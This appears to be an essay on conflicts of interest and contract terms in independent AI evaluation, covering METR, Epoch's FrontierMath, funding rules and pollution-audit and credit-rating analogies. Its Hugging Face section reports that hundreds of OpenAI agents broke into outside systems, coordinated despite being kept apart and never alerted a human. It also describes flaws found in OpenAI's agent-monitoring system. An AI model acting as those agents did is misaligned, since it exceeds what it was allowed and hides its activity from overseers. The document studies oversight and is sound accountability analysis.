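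OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and so needed less time. The claim has some merit, since a program can run hundreds of tasks overnight. Also, the long period before GPT-4's release didn't produce a thorough outside evaluation, because ARC never got to test the final version. But automation doesn't help much when an evaluator has to work out why a model behaved strangely, or start again because the model has changed.

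METR's account of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation shows how this can happen. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second version as final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally run its evaluations again. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The whole evaluation took two weeks. METR didn't say that OpenAI had broken any promise, and the terms OpenAI has published contain no promise that it could have broken.

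METR also had to trust OpenAI with its test questions. The versions that showed the model's reasoning came without "zero data retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI would keep no copy of what the evaluator sent. Test questions lose much of their value if a model is trained on them.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 the relationship faced a much harder test, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it was reviewing the incident with external advisers, and announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. METR's *Updates* page lists a post from 28 July on how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. The published contract passages did not oblige OpenAI to invite outside assessors.

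The standard terms, which lift restrictions on findings when a model is released, would have suited this inquiry badly. The main model involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, negotiated different terms, which they explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, it could remove any non-public information. The two sides would try to agree on wording to tell readers where something was missing, and METR would put a redaction statement at the top of the report, saying whether OpenAI had removed important information that the text didn't mention.

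These terms improved on those of November 2025, which kept the agreement itself secret and let OpenAI reject a whole report. OpenAI could still cut much of a report, because nearly all the evidence was non-public. The redaction statement gave it a reason to hold back, since readers would now see that a serious cut had been made.

OpenAI also controlled which questions the investigators would answer. Six of the seven were similar to ones METR had proposed in its post. OpenAI added the other, which was about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded three other matters that METR had raised in the post: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.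 The period under review ended on 13 July, although the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

What the investigators could see improved over three visits:

| Visit (2026) | Agents' transcripts available | How complete the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's later estimate |
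| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages |

The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI also supplied the contents of the message board the agents had used to coordinate. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth. To analyze the material, they used about $400,000 in free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had made up about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes described the attackers' conduct too charitably, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception in its analysis.

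On 3 August, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for more data but offered to go ahead without it, provided they could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full data would take too long to assemble. In their next draft, on 7 August, the investigators noted that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI confirmed this and invited them back to examine a much larger set. It may simply have finished collecting the data by then, but a published statement that investigators had seen less than a third of the activity would have been embarrassing. The investigators could write that statement without having a right to sue, though they relied on OpenAI to leave it in the report.

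OpenAI saw and commented on several drafts of the report between 1 and 24 August. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the authors paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, some figures, parts of certain agents' names, and the method behind one estimate of missing data. The report discloses these cuts. According to the redaction statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes.

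The report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone also changed in response to OpenAI's comments, whereas nine months earlier METR had said that OpenAI's review led to no changes of tone. An edit to the tone may make a report fairer or merely gentler, and outsiders can't tell which without the earlier drafts. The report acknowledges that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that its writers knew a report on a serious incident could discourage developers from inviting investigators again. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The theory predicts this pressure for an evaluator that values future access, but METR was also worried about access for other investigators and to other companies.

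The investigators nevertheless stood by their substantive claims and conclusions on the questions they had agreed to answer. The report gives reasonable grounds for believing them. By the third visit, they had checked whether their evidence was complete instead of taking OpenAI's word for it. They picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents in their transcripts. They also published findings that were bad for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, about 700 had joined the attack, and the investigators found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human.

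The inquiry gave the public more information than OpenAI's account alone would have. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood's analysis runs to 91 pages and OpenAI's own report, published the same day, runs to 37. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, whereas METR's does. But neither report served as a check on the other. OpenAI had read METR's drafts and used the findings in its analysis, while METR's investigators saw OpenAI's report only when it came out and had no mandate to confirm it.

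Several readers thought the investigators had conceded too much. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and deny the investigators access to the next incident. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, by law if necessary. Another thought METR should have withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused to let it look into how the agents' coordination began. Withdrawing would have put real pressure on OpenAI, which had already announced the assessment and would have had to explain why it had ended. But the public would have lost the investigators' analysis and the excerpts they published from the agents' reasoning. METR instead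 accepted the limits and listed them. That choice makes sense if future investigations win better terms, but it is harder to defend if these terms become standard.

### The test of OpenAI's internal monitoring

While the Hugging Face inquiry was under way, METR and Redwood were also testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Each sent one researcher, and the work ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The terms gave the researchers more access in exchange for less freedom to publish. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reports that they could consult OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

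METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system and reported them to the company in a 61-page private document. A broad public summary followed on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had agreed in advance that, this time, they could not independently tell readers what it had redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the pilot was never supposed to make the system fully transparent to the public. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of the weaknesses could help someone exploit them, but this doesn't justify hiding whether anything was redacted. Earlier in October, in a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, OpenAI had said that its standard practice was to let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

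METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards and would shape its future work with outside evaluators. It told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

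## Who pays the evaluator

A contract can also stop an evaluator from revealing who paid for its work. This happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models) that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. It was meant to measure how well AI could handle very hard mathematics, and more than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded a pilot. To build the full benchmark, Epoch approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, whose models it would test.

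### FrontierMath and an oral promise

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could read the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else, so OpenAI could study most of the test while its competitors could not.

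Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI gave permission only ahead of unveiling its o3 model on 20 December. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's demonstration. On 20 December, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. It did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to the solutions.

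In January 2025 an Epoch contractor drew attention to the arrangement in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement. They had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors, to keep the questions from leaking. The contractor believed most of them expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers fully private.

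Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who funded the benchmark and what data OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later said that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them, without naming the company. The contract therefore doesn't explain why many contributors didn't know that an AI developer was paying.

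Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train its models on the problems. This promise mattered most to the benchmark's credibility, but it was not in a contract, as Epoch's own duty of secrecy was. Several readers urged Epoch to get it in writing. An oral promise can be legally binding, but Epoch would have had to prove what OpenAI had promised, and "training" is ambiguous. A developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by running it on many experimental models and keeping whichever changes raise the score. A written agreement could have said whether OpenAI was allowed to do this. As one commenter pointed out, it would also have exposed OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower had revealed a breach.

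One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that a written promise would be much more reassuring, because outsiders might have no way to check that OpenAI had kept it, and people often train on test data without noticing. This is a good objection. Whether a promise is self-enforcing depends on how much a developer loses if caught breaking it and how likely it is to be caught, and putting the promise in writing does little to change the second.

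OpenAI had reason to keep the promise because, as Besiroglu noted, developers benefit greatly from tests their models haven't seen. But OpenAI also stood to gain from an impressive public score, and it could have used other problems to measure its progress privately. The oral promise probably made deliberate training on the answers less likely, but it gave the public little basis for trusting the score.

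The 50 problems with secret solutions offered better protection because they gave Epoch a way to detect cheating. A model that had learned the answers to the other 250 should do noticeably worse on these. But even if the two sets are equally hard, a model that can solve about a quarter of such problems will often have scores that differ by several percentage points by chance. Only a gap of about 13 points or more would be strong evidence that something was wrong. The test could expose a model that had memorised the answers wholesale, but it would probably miss a smaller unfair advantage.

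The set wasn't ready when OpenAI published its score. Besiroglu's comment gave the impression that it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer personally believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had finished its own evaluation.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. Epoch kept working with OpenAI after the dispute. OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems, and Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists two more projects with OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. The page gives amounts for most donations but not for work that companies commission, so readers cannot tell how much of Epoch's funding comes from OpenAI.

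### What evaluators accept

Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from developers. METR refuses it, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. The position of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) differs because it is a think tank that promotes auditing and develops standards for it, though it also plans some pilot audits. Miles Brundage, who co-founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI, describes its funding in *The Launch of AVERI*.

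| Organisation | What it takes from developers | Rules and disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Free use of models, but no payment | No donations from employees of frontier AI companies; reports disclose conflicts it can't remove |
| Apollo Research | Generally a fee at market rates | No fee that depends on results; no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates; staff with a financial interest in a company do not evaluate it |
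| Epoch AI | Fees at least as high as industry consultants charge | Discloses sponsorship and data access; favours projects where it has full editorial independence |
| AVERI | Has been offered free use of models by five companies | Accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies; no donor provides most of its funding |

METR says that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it acknowledges that developers give it free credits for using their models. OpenAI counts such credits as compensation, so by its definition METR is paid in kind. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, either as direct payment or by covering the cost of using its models, and says that some decline.

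A theft gave outsiders some idea of how large the free credits that developers give evaluators are. METR (2026) disclosed that an intruder had broken into one of its systems and used about $600,000 worth of credits from one developer over three weeks. METR failed to notice partly because its own evaluations routinely use so much computing.

METR could probably afford to buy much of this itself. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Most of its money comes from foundations, pooled charitable funds and individuals, and some comes from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

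METR and AVERI also disagree about donations from people who work at AI companies. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage said that AVERI's donors from AI companies knew about the problems inside those companies and wanted more accountability. The donors may well be sincere, and AVERI doesn't accept donations from executives. But employees often own shares in their companies, and an evaluator that relied on their donations would have a reason to avoid findings that alienated them. The risk is smaller for AVERI because it doesn't intend to make a business of auditing. By January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

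The AI Underwriting Company, which insures against AI risks, is another AVERI donor with an interest in its work. An insurer may benefit if audits become common, but it also has good reason to want them to be accurate, because it pays when an auditor underestimates a risk. It is therefore more informative to know which result would benefit a donor than to know that the donor has a stake in evaluation.

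### Whether developers should pay

The best argument for fees is that thorough testing is expensive and the companies that make it necessary can afford it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said his team would need to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test models properly. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. An AI company dismissed his concern and suggested its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

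Donations can pay for outside evaluations, but donors may lose interest or prefer other projects. Income from fees can grow as companies release more models and need more tests. Charging fees also stops charities from subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, which is one reason Epoch gives for charging as much as consultants do. Evaluators that donors don't know, or don't agree with, may be unable to operate without fees.

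An evaluator that refuses developers' fees can still be biased by its donors. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying AI risks. Donors worried about catastrophe might be more willing to renew support for an evaluator that keeps finding reasons to worry. This would push METR's conclusions in the opposite direction from a developer's money, but would not necessarily make them more accurate.

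The case against fees is that they give an evaluator more to lose if the developer ends the relationship. Suppose publishing a harsh passage is worth 4 to the evaluator, access to the developer's models is worth 1 per period, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so that all future access is worth 9 today. If publishing carries a one in four chance that the developer ends the relationship, the evaluator's expected loss is 0.25 × 9, or 2.25, and it publishes. If the developer also pays a fee with a net value to the evaluator of 1 per period, the expected loss doubles to 4.5. That is more than the 4 gained by publishing, so the evaluator softens the passage.

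The developer in this example never makes the fee depend on the result. Apollo's rule against fees that depend on results, and OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't pay them, prevent the crudest kind of bribery. But the evaluator still wants the next contract, so it has a reason to please the developer. Guaranteeing the fee for several years would reduce this pressure, and so would guaranteeing access. Free credits create the same pressure as fees unless the evaluator can easily replace them.

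Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say research on financial auditing shows that monetary incentives bias findings in favour of management. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Apollo's ban on separate grants and investments addresses this risk, since side payments could influence an evaluator even if the evaluation fee was modest.

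Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises the same concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said that specialists from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would work inside Anthropic as evaluators, and that Anthropic would pay for this directly because the work was urgent. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Accenture is large enough to depend much less on any one evaluation contract than a small nonprofit does, but it might not want to embarrass a company whose products it promotes.

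Anthropic said that in the long term, pooled or government money should fund evaluations. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the inspection organisations known as TÜV. Pooled funding lets an industry pay for inspections without each company paying its own inspector. But if companies can still choose their inspectors, lenient ones will get more work. A field experiment with pollution auditors tested what happens when companies no longer control who inspects them or how the inspectors are paid.

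### Conflicts that funding rules miss

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and then spent three years at OpenAI. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop AI evaluations, and that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names two recent METR recruits, Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from DeepMind.

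People who have worked at a developer know where problems are likely to be and which answers sound evasive. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who previously worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise and will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. A rule against hiring from developers would exclude many of the best candidates. It might not make evaluators stricter, since people who leave a company over safety may be harder on it than a stranger.

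Moves from evaluators to AI companies are more worrying. Kahn reports that AI companies often make lucrative offers to the few people qualified to audit them. An evaluator who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be agreeable, even if their employer takes no money from the industry. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with regulators who later work for the firms they supervised. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would reduce the temptation, but would also make evaluation a less attractive career for people AI companies want to hire.

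Former employees of a developer may still own its shares when they join an evaluator, and sometimes they can't sell them for years. Barnes, who heads METR, sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She has also disclosed that when she left OpenAI, she signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company, though legal advice later persuaded her that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. METR tested GPT-4, and no rule about funding would have revealed that its head had made this promise to OpenAI.

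Evaluation organisations can own shares as well. Epoch invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI companies, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more to spend if AI becomes more important. A single benchmark result is unlikely to affect such a portfolio much. But Apollo's rule would stop an employee from evaluating a company they have a financial interest in, and an organisation can't recuse itself from its own work as easily as an employee can.

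Donors' shares are harder to assess. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major funder of AI safety work, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the stake was at most 0.8% of the company, which could be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says the shares are all in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit.

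Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged that this wealth supports METR through the foundation Good Ventures and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Protos did not check the allegation, and neither organisation appears on METR's published list of supporters, which is incomplete. Coefficient Giving does fund AVERI and Epoch, including a grant of $22.7 million to Epoch in October 2026, but its chief executive says it did not receive the Anthropic shares. A donor's shares probably influence an evaluator's findings less than shares held by the evaluator's own staff would, because the staff don't profit from the donor's shares. But a ban on money from developers and their employees would still allow funding from a donor who holds shares in a developer.

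Personal ties are also common in such a small field. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people directly involved in one of its assessments had close personal relationships with company staff. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. METR has adopted a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs the skills an assessment needs against the risk of bias. Readers can discount a finding when such ties are disclosed, but they have no good way of knowing by how much.

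Even an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a developer would depend on it for access. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free computing credits give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, and that concern for these relationships shaped its 2026 risk report on four developers. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could replace many of the free credits, but it can't buy access to a model that a company hasn't released.

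SecureBio's experience with OpenAI's Astra model shows how little bargaining power an evaluator can have. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days before the release, although AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that changing this would require laws that mandate outside evaluations and specify their extent.

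## What an experiment on pollution auditors shows

A law that requires outside audits does not by itself produce honest ones. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside environmental audit every year. The auditor spent about a day at the factory in each of three seasons, measured pollution from the boiler chimney and the waste pipe, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in which about half of the factories studied neither chose nor paid their auditors.

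The old system had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Before the experiment, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and factories that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 on average. Doing the work properly at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

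### The new system

The researchers picked 633 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that seemed to fall under the audit rules. Just before the 2009 audit season, they randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system. They then gathered more detailed information and dropped plants that didn't need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups. That left 473 plants, mostly textile factories, with 233 under the new system and 240 under the old one.

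Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of what the report said. This covered the cost of auditing an average plant and left a small profit. More auditors volunteered than the researchers needed.

Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen, though the experiment included no penalty for failing one in the first year. If each visit's chance of a backcheck was independent of the others, an auditor who made up the results of ten visits had an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

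In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the college readings, a measure of how widely those readings vary. They averaged these scores separately for six measures of water pollution and three of air pollution, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the college's exactly scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

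### False reports and real pollution

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups:

| | Old system: auditors | Old system: colleges | New system: auditors | New system: colleges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
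| Airborne particle readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The clustering of particle readings just below the limit suggests that they invented figures that would satisfy the regulator without looking too good. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

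Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had a record of violations.

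The share of factory readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Factories just over the limit could therefore expect a mild response even if their auditor told the truth. A tentative estimate is that the new system costs about $1,300 per factory and brings $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but this relies on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does.

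### Why no single part gets the credit

Each factory under the new system got the whole package, because the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pooled fee, the backchecks or the bonuses.

The parts also probably depend on each other. If the researchers had only raised the fee, auditors could have pocketed the extra money and kept inventing figures. With backchecks alone, factories would still have hired the auditors they expected to be lenient. With random assignment at the old price, auditors would not have had enough money to take the measurements. Backchecks and random assignment both affected the condition for keeping a promise, because backchecks raised the chance of detection and random assignment meant that a strict auditor no longer lost the factory's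 future business.

Some evidence bears on individual parts of the new system, though none of it comes from random assignment. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution levels from the start, before accuracy affected their pay. The reported levels drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations as the bonuses began. The timing suggests that the bonuses had an effect, but anything else that changed for these auditors at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. Backchecks also seem to have mattered. When colleges began to check factories under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client checked reported more accurately on those factories, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

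### Whether reputation is enough

Reputation mattered in Gujarat's audit market, but factories that wanted a clean report looked for auditors known for leniency. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that a reputation for accuracy also brought higher fees, but this was not enough to keep the market honest. Whether reputation disciplines a paid assessor depends on whose good opinion earns the assessor money.

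Credit rating agencies are a harder test of the case for reputation, because the public has heard of them and their ratings are useless to anyone who doesn't believe them. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to read ratings without subscribing (Jeon and Lovo, 2013, *Credit Rating Industry*). This gives the agencies a reason to rate borrowers too favorably, but they argue that doing so would lose them the trust on which their whole business depends.

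Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet tested this answer with a formal model in *Rating the raters* (2009). Investors in the model can't tell whether an agency is committed to the truth or honest only when that is profitable. The agency's reputation is the probability they assign to it being committed to the truth. The better its reputation, the more it can charge for a high rating. A project with a low rating doesn't go ahead, so the agency earns nothing from it. If an opportunistic agency finds that a project is bad, it must choose between giving up the fee and giving a high rating that may ruin its reputation if the borrower defaults.

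Reputation keeps this agency honest only if it earns enough of its income from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time. A trusted agency can charge the most for a good rating, so it has the most to gain by abusing that trust. Mathis and colleagues cite as evidence that, over the eight years they examined, the three main agencies gave their top grade to a growing share of securities backed by risky US mortgages, other things being equal. This fits their model, but honest error could explain some of it. In 2007 the agency Fitch was using a rating model that assumed house prices would keep rising and broke down if they fell by 2%.

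Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that competition for borrowers' business made credit ratings less reliable. They studied ratings of US companies and their bonds from 1995 to 2006, when Fitch was growing into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to see how Moody's and S&P responded.

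As Fitch's share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose. When its share increased by a typical amount, between one in nine and one in five companies had a rating one step higher, depending on the method. Ratings also became less informative. Where competition was weak, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where competition was strong, in one version of the analysis. The link between ratings and the interest rates that investors demanded weakened by about a third.

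Nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the worse ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked the most likely causes. Fitch did not grow faster where borrowing was booming. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, so default had not become harder to foresee there. Borrowers could not easily hide a bad rating either, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every US corporate bond whether or not the borrower paid. The most plausible explanation, in line with Klein and Leffler's model, is that a new competitor reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting.

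Competition doesn't always have this effect. When S&P entered the market for rating insurers, which one agency had dominated, it applied stricter standards than that agency, according to research that Jeon and Lovo summarise. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors pay these analysts indirectly and can check their forecasts against the market within months. Rating agencies, by contrast, are paid by borrowers, and a bond rating may not be fully tested for ten or twenty years. An AI evaluator who judges the risk of a catastrophe gets even less feedback, because most dangerous models will probably never cause one.

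Law can further weaken reputation as a check. US rules allowed many institutions to hold only bonds with a good rating from an approved agency, so borrowers needed ratings whether or not anyone trusted the ratings. Jeon and Lovo note that the main agencies remained very powerful after the financial crisis badly damaged their reputations. AI auditors could end up in the same position if the law requires audits and developers can choose their auditors.

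In 2010, Congress told the US financial regulator to study a remedy much like random assignment. A board would pick the rating agency to give a complex product its first rating, although the borrower would still pay. The borrower could still shop around for more ratings, which is one reason to restrict rival assessments as well as assign the assessor. Mathis and colleagues favour a "platform-pays" model, which would put an intermediary between borrowers and agencies.

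### Repeated visits by the same people

Auditors may be more lenient with a factory they know, even when they have no financial reason to be. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. General auditing experience seems to help, since teams with less experience or training reported fewer violations. The audits were not part of an experiment, so the factories that saw the same auditor again may have differed from the rest in other ways.

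Auditors in the same study reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Harvard Business School's summary of the Gujarat experiment for managers, applies the experiment's lesson about payment to supply chains as well. The summary states that audits under the old system were 80% more likely to be falsely favourable, which understates the difference. False reports of compliance fell by 80% under the new system, so they had been about five times as common under the old one.

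This complicates the case for repeated dealing. An evaluator that returns to the same developer learns its systems, and METR's employee at Anthropic found a flaw that a newcomer would probably have missed. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors who need a long time to learn a client's books should stay for more than a year. As a compromise, an evaluation organisation could keep working with the same developer but regularly change the people who do the work. This would be hard for an organisation with only a few dozen staff.

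### What carries over to AI

Brundage and colleagues draw on other industries for their AI auditing proposals, several of which resemble the Gujarat reforms. They want standard terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

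The regulator in Gujarat could already take away an auditor's certificate, but the threat achieved little when nobody routinely repeated the auditor's work. An AI accreditation body that approved applicants and read their reports, without repeating any of the tests, would be close to the system that failed there.

Redoing the tests is much harder in AI. A college could repeat a particle reading because everyone agreed on the unit, the method and the legal limit. A second AI evaluator could come close to this by rerunning a benchmark and comparing the scores, if the developer kept the exact version of the model and let the evaluator use it with the same settings. But no instrument measures whether a model is likely to sabotage its developer. Two careful evaluators can read the same evidence and disagree, so a bonus for matching the second opinion would reward evaluators for guessing what their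 colleagues think.

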